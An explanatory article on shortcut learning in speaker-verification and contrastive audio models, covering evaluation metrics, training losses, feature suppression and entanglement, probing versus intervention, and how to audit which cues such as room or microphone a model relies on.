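# Shortcut learning and feature entanglement in speaker and audio models

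## How speaker models are trained and what a shortcut is

Speaker verification means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. It is used to approve bank transactions, unlock phones and compare voices in forensic work, according to the review *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026). Current systems use a neural network to turn each recording into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Developers train the network on thousands of speakers so that embeddings of the same speaker lie close together and those of different speakers lie far apart. This kind of training, which makes distance reflect a chosen relation, is called metric learning.

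The training labels give only speaker identities. They do not specify whether the network should separate speakers by voice, accent, microphone or room echo, and in many collections these vary together. A network can therefore reach a low error rate in ways its users did not intend, which researchers call shortcut learning. It also occurs in image and text models, and much of the vocabulary comes from research on those models.

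### From a recording to a decision

*VoxCeleb* (Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman, 2017) describes a pipeline that first converts speech into a spectrogram. A three-second clip, measured 16,000 times a second, is a list of 48,000 numbers. Software slides a 25-millisecond window along the clip in 10-millisecond steps and computes how much energy each window holds at each frequency. The resulting spectrogram is a grid of 512 frequencies by 300 moments. The software then rescales every frequency row to a common mean and spread. When done separately for each recording, this also cancels any fixed boost that a microphone gives to some frequencies, but it doesn't remove echo or background noise.

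The network processes the grid much as it would an image. It averages over time, so clips of any length give an output of the same size, and it ends in an embedding of 1,024 numbers, though many newer networks produce 192. Two embeddings are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, and embeddings at right angles score 0. Cosine is the standard score because current training methods shape these angles directly, as Chen, Dong and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026). If the score exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the two recordings as the same speaker.

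Suppose a test has ten trials with these made-up scores:

- Same speaker: 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.35
- Different speakers: 0.61, 0.41, 0.30, 0.22, 0.10

With the threshold at 0.50, the system wrongly rejects one of five same-speaker pairs (scored 0.35) and wrongly accepts one of five different-speaker pairs (scored 0.61). Both error rates are 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false acceptance but doubles the false rejection rate to 40%. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%.

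The EER treats the two errors alike, which rarely suits an application. Detection cost (DCF) weights them:

cost = C_miss × P_target × miss rate + C_fa × (1 − P_target) × false-acceptance rate

C_miss and C_fa are the weights given to each type of error, and P_target is the share of attempts expected to be genuine. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) sets both weights to 1 and P_target to 0.05. On the ten scores above, the EER threshold of 0.50 gives a detection cost of 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.20, and a threshold of 0.65 gives 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Dividing these by 0.05, the cost of rejecting everyone, gives normalised costs of 4.0 and 0.4. So where impostors are common, the EER threshold can have four times the cost of rejecting everyone. Papers usually report the lowest normalised cost over all thresholds (minDCF), which is 0.4 here.

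Neither measure shows which feature produced the scores. If each speaker in the test had been recorded in only one room, a network that compares rooms could produce the same ten numbers as one that compares voices.

### Three families of training loss

A training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and training adjusts the network to lower it. *In defence of metric learning for speaker recognition* (Chung, Huh and colleagues, 2020) compared the main losses on the same networks and data.

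*Classification with a margin* treats each training speaker as a class, 5,994 of them in that comparison. Along with the network, training fits one direction in the embedding space for each speaker. The loss falls as an embedding's cosine with its own speaker's direction rises above its cosines with the others. AM-Softmax first subtracts a fixed margin, such as 0.2, from the correct cosine, so the loss stays high if that cosine is only slightly larger than the others. AAM-Softmax adds the margin to the angle instead. After training, developers discard the speaker directions and keep the network.

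*Comparison with a speaker's average* needs no stored directions. Each training batch contains a few recordings from each of many speakers. For each speaker, the prototypical loss holds out one embedding and averages the rest. The loss falls as the held-out embedding gets closer to its own speaker's average relative to the other speakers' averages in the batch. Generalised end-to-end loss (GE2E) is similar, but holds out each recording in turn.

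*Contrast between pairs* compares recordings directly. Training pulls the two inputs in a positive pair together and pushes the two in a negative pair apart. Here, a positive pair is two recordings of one speaker, and a negative pair is two recordings of different speakers. The triplet loss compares an anchor recording with a positive and a negative, and is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by a set margin. Most random negatives are easy to tell apart from the anchor, so developers search the batch for confusable ones. Other contrastive losses compare one positive pair with many negatives at once.

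On one of the networks, Chung and colleagues measured an EER of 5.82% for plain classification without a margin, and between 2.2% and 2.6% for the margin, average-based and triplet losses at their best settings. The differences within that range are too small to give a developer much reason to prefer one family, and they don't show which features each family leads the network to pick up.

### Two collections of speech

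TIMIT and VoxCeleb recur throughout research on these models, and they differ in almost every respect that matters for shortcuts. *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993) documents 630 speakers of American English, about 70% of them men, who each read ten sentences, or roughly 30 seconds of speech. They all sat in the same noise-isolated booth, and the published recordings come from one model of headset microphone. The room and microphone therefore give a network little help in telling these speakers apart. They may still give some, because the speaker table lists one recording date for each person, so any day-to-day change in the booth could correlate with who is speaking.

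VoxCeleb consists of celebrity speech cut from YouTube videos. Nagrani and colleagues built it without human annotators by tracking faces, checking that the lips moved in time with the sound, and confirming the celebrity's identity by face recognition. The first release, VoxCeleb1, has 1,251 speakers, with an average of 18 videos and 123 clips each, so a typical video supplies about seven clips that share a room, a microphone and often a topic. *VoxCeleb2* (2018) added over a million clips from more than 6,000 celebrities, in settings from studios to stadiums. Researchers usually train on VoxCeleb2 and test on VoxCeleb1, which shares no speakers with VoxCeleb2's training set.

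Error rates on VoxCeleb1-O, the original VoxCeleb1 test list, have fallen steeply. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports an EER of 8.8% for i-vectors, a statistical method that preceded neural embeddings, and 0.8% for the network ECAPA-TDNN. Shangguan and colleagues cite a system at 0.14%. But when they ran 18 public systems on 26 sets of trials covering 11 kinds of condition, including distance, overlapping speech and unfamiliar accents, the best system had an average EER of 9.96%. It builds on the same pretrained speech model as the system at 0.14%. Shortcuts are one possible explanation for part of the gap.

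### Shortcuts, overfitting and domain shift

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In their toy example, a small network classifies pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by location, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes switched corners.

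A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training and benchmark data but not where the model is meant to work. The word also refers to a rule that relies on such a feature. An overfitted network performs far worse on new data of the same kind as its training data, so an ordinary held-out test exposes the fault. A network that relies on a shortcut passes that test because the feature also predicts the right answer in the held-out data. The fault shows up only on data where the feature no longer does so.

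Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Besides the definition by failure under changed conditions, they list a causal definition (the feature's link to the label is not causal) and one based on robustness (tiny adversarial changes to the input upset the feature). The first two can give different answers, for example when a customer always calls the bank from one phone. The sound of the phone predicts the customer in both training and service, so it is not a shortcut under the first definition unless someone else starts using the phone. Under the causal definition, it is a shortcut from the start. Deciding whether a cue is a shortcut therefore requires stating where and against whom the system has to work.

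Li and colleagues propose comparing two features on pairs of inputs where the features conflict. If we apply this to speaker verification, with voice as the right feature and room as the possible shortcut, the bias towards room is the average of two error rates: misses on pairs with one voice in two rooms, and false acceptances on pairs with two voices in one room. A network that compared only rooms would get every such pair wrong and score 1. Random guessing would score 0.5, so a score above zero does not by itself show that the network relies on the room. Showing that also requires the error rates on pairs where room and voice do not conflict.

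Domain shift, a difference between training and test conditions, can raise errors even in a network that learned the right features. Shangguan and colleagues shortened VoxCeleb recordings and found that the mean EER of the 18 systems fell from 31.2% with half a second of speech to 4.7% with three seconds. The higher error on short recordings can be explained without a shortcut, since half a second contains little evidence about anyone's voice. They also caution that public collections mix language, channel (the effects of microphone, room, noise and encoding on a recording) and speaking style, so a high error rate in one group does not show what caused it.

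### Entanglement and suppression

A network can mishandle voice and room in two ways that call for different repairs. Suppose Anna and Ben each record a sentence in a kitchen and in a church, and consider the reading along a single direction of the embedding under three imaginary networks:

| Recording | Room suppressed | Voice suppressed | Voice and room entangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, kitchen | 2 | 0 | 2 |
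| Anna, church | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben, kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, church | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Suppression means that the network discards a feature that was available and predictive. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines a feature as suppressed if the network's embeddings have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. For verification, the network should suppress the room. If it suppresses the voice instead, no later processing of the embedding can recover the voice. Under entanglement, the two properties share directions, so a change in one shifts the score meant for the other. A score of 2 may mean Anna in the kitchen or Ben in the church. The embedding still carries some information about the voice, so a cut-off at 1 identifies the right speaker for three of the four entangled recordings, compared with two of four, which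 is chance, when the voice is suppressed. If another direction carries only the room, one can subtract the room's effect from the score.

In practice both are matters of degree. In *Learning the Unlearned* (2024), a feature counts as more suppressed the less accurately a linear classifier can recover it from the embedding. *Acoustic Teleportation via Disentangled Neural Audio Codec Representations* (2025) describes an audio compressor that produces one embedding for speech and another for room acoustics. In plots of 10 speakers in 100 rooms, the acoustic embeddings grouped clearly by room and the speech embeddings by speaker, but some room information leaked into the speech embeddings. The plots show the embeddings reduced to two dimensions and do not measure how much room information leaked.

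### Encoded and used

A property is encoded if one can predict it from the embedding, and used if changing it changes the model's output. Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a small model trained to predict the property, such as the recording room, from frozen embeddings. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as changing only the room and checking whether the score changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction one of its principles for studying networks, because a probe may detect information that plays no part in the network's computation.

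The clearest measurements come from text. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from context. They erased the directions from which linear probes could read a property, and as a control they erased the same number of random directions. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. A probe for broad parts of speech reached 92%, and erasing that information lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while the random control lowered it only to 90%. Probes could therefore read both properties well, but BERT relied on only parts of speech to predict words in this test. The phrase result depends somewhat on the task. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, as in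 BERT's training, erasing phrase information lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

Audio models, too, can represent information without fully using it. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested whether four language models that accept sound could tell questions from statements, or one emotion from another, by tone of voice. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, the right category could be read from the model's late layers. In seven, the spoken tone still helped the answers less than a written description of it did. Editing the internal state shifted the answers in the predicted direction, so the information could affect them but normally had too little effect.

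In speaker verification, the cosine score is computed directly from the embedding, with no further layers that could ignore part of it, so a feature's effect on the score depends on how large it is in the embedding. A probe can amplify a faint trace of the room until it predicts the room almost perfectly, even though the same trace barely changes the embedding's direction and therefore the score. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which speech sounds were decodable from the top layers of a speaker-identification model but accounted for a negligible share of the variation in those layers. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the finding that speaker embeddings also encode recording conditions, which is a reason to test for a shortcut but does not by itself establish one.

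### The order of work in an audit

An auditor first specifies which cues the system may rely on and where it has to work. The auditor then builds trials in which permitted and forbidden cues support opposite answers, for example by pairing recordings of one speaker in two rooms and of two speakers in one room. Next come probes, which take little effort and narrow the list of cues the system might be using, followed by interventions to find out which of those cues change the score. These tests cover only cues that somebody thought of, so the auditor also has to search for other shortcuts. After the developers repair the model by changing the data, the loss or the network, the auditor tests it again with trials that weren't used in the repair. The auditor also checks the other cues, because a network that has lost one shortcut may start to depend on another.

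## Why a training loss can be met with the wrong features

A network can lower its training loss with any feature that separates the training pairs, even one the developers did not intend. InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that compares one positive pair with many negatives, is a useful example because it can be worked out by hand for a few recordings, and because much of the theory about shortcuts in metric learning concerns it or a similar loss.

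### The InfoNCE loss

For each anchor recording, a training batch supplies one positive and m negatives. The network, or encoder, turns each of them into an embedding of length 1. Write s⁺ for the cosine between the anchor and the positive, and s₁ to sₘ for the cosines between the anchor and the negatives. Then

loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(sₘ/τ) ) ]

The exponentials turn every cosine into a weight greater than zero. The fraction is the positive's share of the total weight, which one can read as the probability of picking the positive out of m + 1 candidates. The loss is the negative logarithm of this share, so it is 0 when the share is 1 and grows as the share shrinks. An encoder that maps every recording to the same point gives all candidates equal weight, so its loss is log(m + 1).

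The temperature τ sets how steeply the weights grow with the cosine. At a temperature of 0.5, a candidate with cosine 1 has 14 times the weight of one with cosine −1/3. At 0.1, it has more than 600,000 times the weight. Robinson and colleagues derive that the force pushing a negative away from the anchor is proportional to that negative's share of the total weight. So negatives far from the anchor barely affect training, and a low temperature concentrates the force on the closest ones.

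The formula contains no term for voice or room. The only information about what the developers want lies in their choice of pairs.

### A calculation with four recordings

In a small example, four recordings each have a different voice and a different room, and each is cut into two clips. The anchor and the positive are the two clips of one recording, and the three negatives come from the other recordings. Four points on a sphere are furthest apart at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where the cosine between any two is −1/3. A "room encoder" maps each room to its own corner regardless of the voice, and a "voice encoder" maps each voice to its own corner regardless of the room.

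At a temperature of 0.5, the positive has a weight of e² = 7.39 and each negative has a weight of e^(−2/3) = 0.51. The positive's share is 7.39 / (7.39 + 3 × 0.51) = 0.83, and the loss is 0.19. Both encoders have this same loss because in these pairs the voice changes whenever the room does.

If the positive instead comes from a recording of the same speaker in another room, and one negative comes from the anchor's room, the room encoder's weight for the positive drops to 0.51 and its weight for that negative rises to 7.39. The positive's share falls to 0.06 and the loss rises to 2.86, which is worse than the 1.39 of an encoder that maps everything to one point. The voice encoder's loss stays at 0.19.

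The table also shows the effect of each change separately. The last column shows a third encoder that joins the voice and room embeddings with equal weight, so its cosine is the average of the other two encoders' cosines.

| Pairs | Room encoder | Voice encoder | Joint encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive from the anchor's room, negatives from other rooms | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Positive from another room | 1.39 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
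| One negative from the anchor's room | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Both changes | 2.86 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

Either change alone puts the voice encoder ahead. The first row matters in practice because speaker models are often trained without labels on positive pairs whose halves both come from one recording. On such pairs, an encoder can reach a loss of 0.19 whether it ignores the room, ignores the voice, or keeps both.

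### What the loss permits in theory

Robinson and colleagues prove a general version of the first row. In their model, several independent features, such as voice and room, generate each input. An encoder suppresses a feature if the feature's value does not affect the distribution of the embeddings. It *distinguishes* the feature if the distributions for any two different values have disjoint support, meaning they never overlap.

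An encoder may neither suppress a feature nor distinguish it. In the example of Anna and Ben, the entangled network did not suppress the voice, because the two speakers' readings differed overall. It did not distinguish the voice either, because a reading of 2 occurred for both speakers.

Their Proposition 1 states that, for any feature, there is an encoder that suppresses it and an encoder that distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible loss. The proof needs strong assumptions:

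- The number of negatives grows without limit.
- Each feature is spread uniformly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embeddings.
- The two inputs of a positive pair share every feature and differ only by random alterations, from which an encoder can still recover the features.
- The encoder can be any function, with no limit set by a network's architecture.

With unlimited negatives, the loss splits into two terms. One is smallest when positives have identical embeddings, and the other when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. An encoder that outputs only the value of a single feature minimizes both terms, whichever feature it outputs. Positives share that feature, so their embeddings are identical, and the feature is uniformly distributed, so the embeddings cover the sphere evenly.

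The proposition shows that a developer cannot always avoid suppression by minimising the loss more thoroughly. However, it assumes that rooms and voices are uniformly distributed on a sphere, which real ones are not, and it does not apply when positives come from different rooms. It also does not predict how often training will produce the wrong encoder.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, blame incomplete minimisation of the loss instead. They take the best solution for an embedding too small to keep everything in the input, then lengthen the embedding with zeros. This leaves the cosines, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Under a condition on the curvature of the loss, the padded solution is a local minimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and training can stall. The lowest achievable loss hardly falls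 beyond about 200 dimensions, so the stalled network's loss may be very close to the optimum even though the network still lacks a feature. The two explanations are compatible, since both prove only that bad solutions exist, not that a network starting from random weights will reach one.

### Suppression in trained networks

Experiments on images show that trained networks do meet a loss with the wrong features. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) built datasets with controllable competing features. In one, they added a random number to each photograph as extra image channels, using the same number for both images in a positive pair. They found that a few bits of easy shared information could suppress the other features, and in some cases prevent the network from learning them. A few bits can have this effect because nine yes-or-no distinctions are enough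 to single out one input among 512.

*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports a similar case, in which SimCLR was trained on photographs that each had a different watermark added to the corner. SimCLR is a common method that makes positive pairs by cropping and altering the same image twice. The loss quickly fell to zero once the network had learned the watermarks, which left little gradient for learning anything else. Without watermarks, the loss fell much more slowly. An unusually fast drop in training loss is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, though an easy dataset could produce the same curve.

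Robinson and colleagues tested whether encoders with a lower loss learn better features. They used two datasets. Trifeature has 100,000 images that combine ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, and STL-digits has photographs of objects with copies of a handwritten digit laid over them. They trained 33 encoders on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits with SimCLR, varying the temperature and the difficulty of the negatives. On Trifeature they left out SimCLR's usual colour changes, so the two images in a positive pair always had the same colour. They then measured how well a linear classifier could predict each feature from the embeddings.

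Encoders with a lower loss gave better readout of colour and digits, but worse readout of shape, texture and objects. A developer who picked the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore tend to get one that represented the harder features badly. The researchers computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5, whatever temperature they had trained with. The correlation is across encoders with different settings, so it does not show that shape readout gets worse as the loss falls within a single training run.

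A high temperature and easy negatives gave good colour readout but poor shape and texture readout. A low temperature and hard negatives reversed this. Colour was the easy feature in that a linear classifier could read it well even from an untrained network. On STL-digits, training with the easiest settings made object readout worse than it was before training.

Proposition 2 offers an explanation for the trade-off. Suppose the anchor, the positive and all the negatives in each comparison have the same value of some feature, though that value may differ between comparisons. Then, under the same uniformity assumption and with unlimited negatives, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. The feature cannot help to pick out the positive, and encoding it at all would make the embeddings cover the sphere less evenly. Hard negatives resemble the anchor in the features the encoder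 already uses, so training on them pushes the encoder towards new features but also away from the old ones.

In a speaker model, this effect can help or hurt. Batches recorded entirely in one room should push the network to discard information about the room, which the developers want, but batches of speakers with similar pitch should push it to discard pitch, which may be a legitimate cue to identity. Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification to avoid sacrificing one feature for another.

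### Which features training tends to find

If many encoders reach the same loss, the training procedure determines which one is learned. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions even where complex ones would fit the data equally well. This simplicity bias often helps, because simple rules tend to hold on new data, but it favours a shortcut when the shortcut is simpler than the right feature.

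*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can reach the lowest contrastive loss without keeping the feature that identifies the class. The proof is for a linear model and a variant of the loss that uses squares instead of logarithms. Each input contains a class feature, such as dog or cat, and an irrelevant one, such as grass or forest. If the embedding has too few dimensions to hold every feature, and the class feature varies less across the data than the features that fill the available dimensions, the lowest-loss solution with the smallest weights discards the class feature completely. Some other solutions with the same loss keep it.

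A longer embedding would solve that problem, but a second theorem describes a case where it does not help. In this case, there are so many irrelevant features that almost every example has its own, and the random alterations used to make positive pairs disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant one intact. The solution with the smallest weights then drops the class feature at any embedding size. Both theorems concern this solution, and it is only a conjecture that gradient descent reaches it with this loss. Simulations of the linear model agreed with the first theorem. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which applies contrastive learning to images of blood cells, also states that existing guarantees that a feature will survive depend on specific assumptions about data, model and optimisation.

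Xue and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on small photographs with two random bits attached. When they raised the network's width setting from 4 to 128, which also enlarged the embedding, accuracy on the finer category labels rose from 34% to 77%. Part of that gain may come from the wider network's greater capacity. With 15 random bits attached to handwritten digits, a larger embedding did not remove the suppression.

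One of their experiments used labels, which makes it closer to speaker training. They trained ResNet-18 with a contrastive loss on 20 broad categories and tested whether a linear classifier could identify 100 finer categories from the embeddings. Accuracy on the finer categories rose for about 200 passes through the data, then fell as the network merged the members of each broad category. If the broad categories were speakers and the finer ones were the rooms in which each speaker had recorded, the same process would remove unwanted information. But if each speaker had used only one room, it could not remove the room information, because the room would distinguish one speaker from another.

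#### Predictivity and availability

Two features can be equally informative but differ in how readily a network learns them. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these two properties predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the share of training examples for which the feature alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They varied availability in synthetic data by making one feature larger in the input, or by passing the other through random nonlinear layers that made it harder to recover.

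They then compared each network's reliance on the more available feature with that of the statistically best classifier for the same data, because even the best classifier may use both features when they are correlated. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favored the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favored it even when it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear rather than linear units.

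The theorems of Hermann and colleagues cover two-layer networks, using approximations for very wide networks and tightly clustered data. In a linear network of this kind, availability does not affect the bias. In one with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's scale in the input and μ is the distance of each class average from the decision boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The output is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's scale is more than 1.24 times the other's. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, since the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. Hermann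 and colleagues call shortcut bias a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear networks, but their evidence for deep networks is experimental.

ResNet-18, trained on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class, was biased towards the shape that covered more of the picture, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable guide. On photographs of birds, ResNet-18 relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or stripping its colour improved recognition of birds shown against the "wrong" background.

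None of these experiments used sound. But a steady hum or an echo affects almost every column of a spectrogram, while a speaker's pronunciation of one vowel affects only a few. By analogy, the sound of the room would be highly available to a speaker model, so it is worth testing early whether the model relies on it.

Training choices can also affect the order in which a network learns features. In their game-theory study, Li and colleagues found that a network classifying coloured digits learned colour first and only later came to rely mainly on shape. Smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it. They also proved that, if the network contains a separate subnetwork for each feature, gradient descent favours the shortcut when run on the whole dataset and the right feature when run on small batches. This may not carry over to contrastive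 losses, where the batch also supplies the negatives, because a smaller batch is less likely to contain a second speaker from the anchor's room.

### When more data removes a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description consists of a rule plus corrections for whatever the rule fails to predict. Its expected length, leaving out a constant, is

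total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example compared with a perfect predictor. A simple rule has a small L and a complex but accurate one has a small D, so which rule has the smaller total, L + ND, depends on N.

Consider three rules for recognising speakers, with made-up values of L and D. The first uses only the room (L = 1,000 bits, D = 0.30). The second uses the voice (L = 10,000 bits, D = 0.05). The third uses the voice and a memorised list of each speaker's microphones (L = 60,000 bits, D = 0).

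| Training examples | Room | Voice | Voice and microphone list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | **4,000** | 10,500 | 60,000 |
| 100,000 | 31,000 | **15,000** | 60,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 601,000 | 110,000 | **60,000** |

Training favors the voice rule when there are between 36,000 and 1,000,000 examples. With fewer examples, it favors a simple shortcut, which can be removed by adding data. Adding data beyond 1,000,000 examples makes training favor a complex shortcut that will fail when speakers change their microphones.

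Marty and colleagues looked for both thresholds in networks trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour was a simple unreliable cue, and watermarks from a bank of patterns were a complex one. To estimate L for a feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative and added up the excess loss until learning was complete, so a rule counts as simple if a network learns it quickly. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the networks changed features had a correlation of 0.976. The change happened at smaller dataset sizes when the colours were noisier and at larger ones when the bank had more watermarks.

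This is good evidence that the account captures the main trade-off in that task. It is less useful for forecasting, because the estimates of L come from training networks. Each candidate rule also used only one feature, while the trained networks moved gradually from one feature to another.

Collecting more of the same data cannot help if every speaker is recorded in a single room that no one else uses. The room rule then makes no mistakes, so its D is zero, and N × D stays at zero however many clips the developers add. Recording the same speakers in each other's rooms would make the rule fail, so D would be positive. A large enough network could still memorise which rooms go with which speaker, as in the third rule.

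Even when the data favour the right feature, a network needs enough training to learn it. Paren (2026) studied this in *Sometimes less is more* using parity features, whose value depends on whether a hidden half of a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make the feature less available, and random label errors make it less predictive. On an 18-bit feature with 80,000 examples, a transformer scored 50%, which is chance, after 10,000 training steps and 100% after 100,000. With 10,000 steps, it did better when trained on 8,000 examples than on 80,000, because it could not fit the larger set in time.

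Paren then combined one feature that always gave the right answer with five shorter ones that gave it 60% of the time. On 8,000 examples, the transformer and a plain multilayer network both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they generally failed to use the reliable feature on new data when it had ten or more bits. When trained on fresh examples at every step, the plain network improved throughout, but the transformer often got worse. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. Whether a larger dataset removes a shortcut also depends on how long the model is trained.

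*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) provides the clearest test in audio of how the kind of training data matters. It studied a model that places audio clips close to the embeddings of their captions and away from those of other captions. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the model's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion from 35% to 21%. Tonmoy then tried to restore emotion recognition with two different datasets. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions mentioned vocal emotion or sounds such as laughter changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while using 7,442 recordings of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in six emotional tones raised it to 51%.

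The difference lay in which features could separate a clip from its negatives. A caption about a man yelling near ducks mentions the yelling, but the ducks are enough to identify the clip. When everyone speaks the same sentences, the words no longer help distinguish clips, so tone of voice becomes useful. Keyword accuracy fell by five points in this second case, the kind of loss one would expect from Proposition 2 for a feature held nearly constant.

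Since the two collections also differed in their audio, Tonmoy kept the 29,428 clips and replaced their 25,392 different captions with 16 that described only the emotional tone. Emotion accuracy rose from 22% to 31%, averaged over three runs. Merely grouping clips with similar scenes into the same batch had no such effect. On a second test with improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20% to 22%. The original test and the actors' recordings both use fixed sentences, so the jump to 51% probably overstates the benefit for ordinary speech.

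The results support the claim that contrastive training encodes a property more reliably when the negatives cannot be separated without it. Tonmoy draws the stronger conclusion that training encodes a property only in that case. But the model had reached 35% on emotion before the speech data was added, apparently without needing emotion to separate its captions. In the four-recording calculation, the joint encoder also kept a feature it did not need without increasing the loss. Tonmoy suggests, but has not tested, that mixing a small controlled collection into a large varied one would weaken the controlled collection's effect, because its clips would then be compared with negatives that are easy to separate. If so, developers who record the same speakers in several rooms should also make sure that those recordings appear in the same batch.

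## Deciding which cues are legitimate and building trials that separate them

Whether a cue is legitimate depends on what the embedding is for. A bank needs to know whether two recordings come from the same person. Developers of voice-cloning software, which produces new speech in a target's voice from a short sample, often use the cosine between speaker embeddings to score how convincing the copy is. Average timbre, the overall colour of a voice, may be enough to tell a bank's customers apart, but not to judge a clone, which can have the right timbre and still get the person's rhythm, intonation and pronunciation wrong. A room cue is not legitimate for either task, because the customer may call from somewhere else, and a clone that reproduces the echo in the sample would score higher without sounding any more like the person.

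### Two standards of legitimacy

Under the listener standard, a cue is legitimate if people use it to recognise a voice. This standard suits the evaluation of voice clones, which usually have to sound right to people, and developers can check the scores against similarity ratings from listeners.

The main objection is that listeners make mistakes. Yang and colleagues' review of what a voice can establish cites an experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person on about 80% of trials, and they correctly identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. A score for clones should match the listeners' identity judgements, because they show how well the clones worked, but a bank's verification system should reject the clones, because accepting one would be a false acceptance. Accents also bias listeners' judgements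 of whether two recordings come from the same person.

Under the stability standard, any feature is legitimate if it stays tied to the person across the conditions where the system has to work, even if people can't hear it. Yang and colleagues explain that a useful feature varies much more between speakers than within one speaker under those conditions. Suppose that customers' average pitches have a standard deviation of 20 hertz, and that one customer's pitch varies from call to call with a standard deviation of 5 hertz. The ratio of the variances is 400 / 25 = 16. If stressful calls raise the standard deviation within a customer to 20 hertz, the ratio falls to 1, and pitch is of little use for identifying the caller.

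This standard lets a machine use cues that people cannot hear, and an auditor can test it by measurement. However, if no customer in the test changes phones, even the sound a phone adds to a recording passes as a stable feature. A feature can also be stable but easy to copy, as timbre is for a cloning system, so the test conditions have to include the attacks that the audited system may face.

The stability standard is better for verification, provided the auditor writes down the conditions, and the listener standard is better for evaluating clones. Under either standard, a resemblance does not prove identity. Yang and colleagues reject the idea of a "voiceprint", a fixed and unique mark like a fingerprint. They recommend reporting a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed evidence if one person made both recordings, divided by its probability if two people did. For example,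 if 80% of same-speaker pairs but only 2% of pairs of unrelated people are about as similar as the two recordings, the ratio is 40. If the other possible speaker is the first speaker's brother, and 20% of pairs of brothers are that similar, the ratio is only 4. A close match may also come from a clone, and detecting synthetic speech is a separate task with its own legitimate cues.

### Verdicts on eight cues

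The table applies the stability standard to verification and the listener standard to clones. It assumes that the verification system must recognise customers on any phone, in any room and whatever they say. A session is one recording occasion and everything particular to it, such as the speaker having a cold.

| Cue | Speaker verification | Evaluation of voice clones |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy, such as the size of the vocal tract | Accept | Accept, but not as the only cue |
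| Habit, such as rhythm, intonation and pronunciation | Accept if it holds across speaking styles | Accept; a convincing copy needs it |
| Language and accent | Accept accent as weak evidence; reject language if customers may switch | Accept accent; reject language if the clone speaks a different one |
| Emotion | Reject | Accept only if the clone should copy the delivery, and score it separately |
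| Spoken content | Reject, unless a secret phrase is part of the login | Reject |
| Duration of the clip | Reject | Reject |
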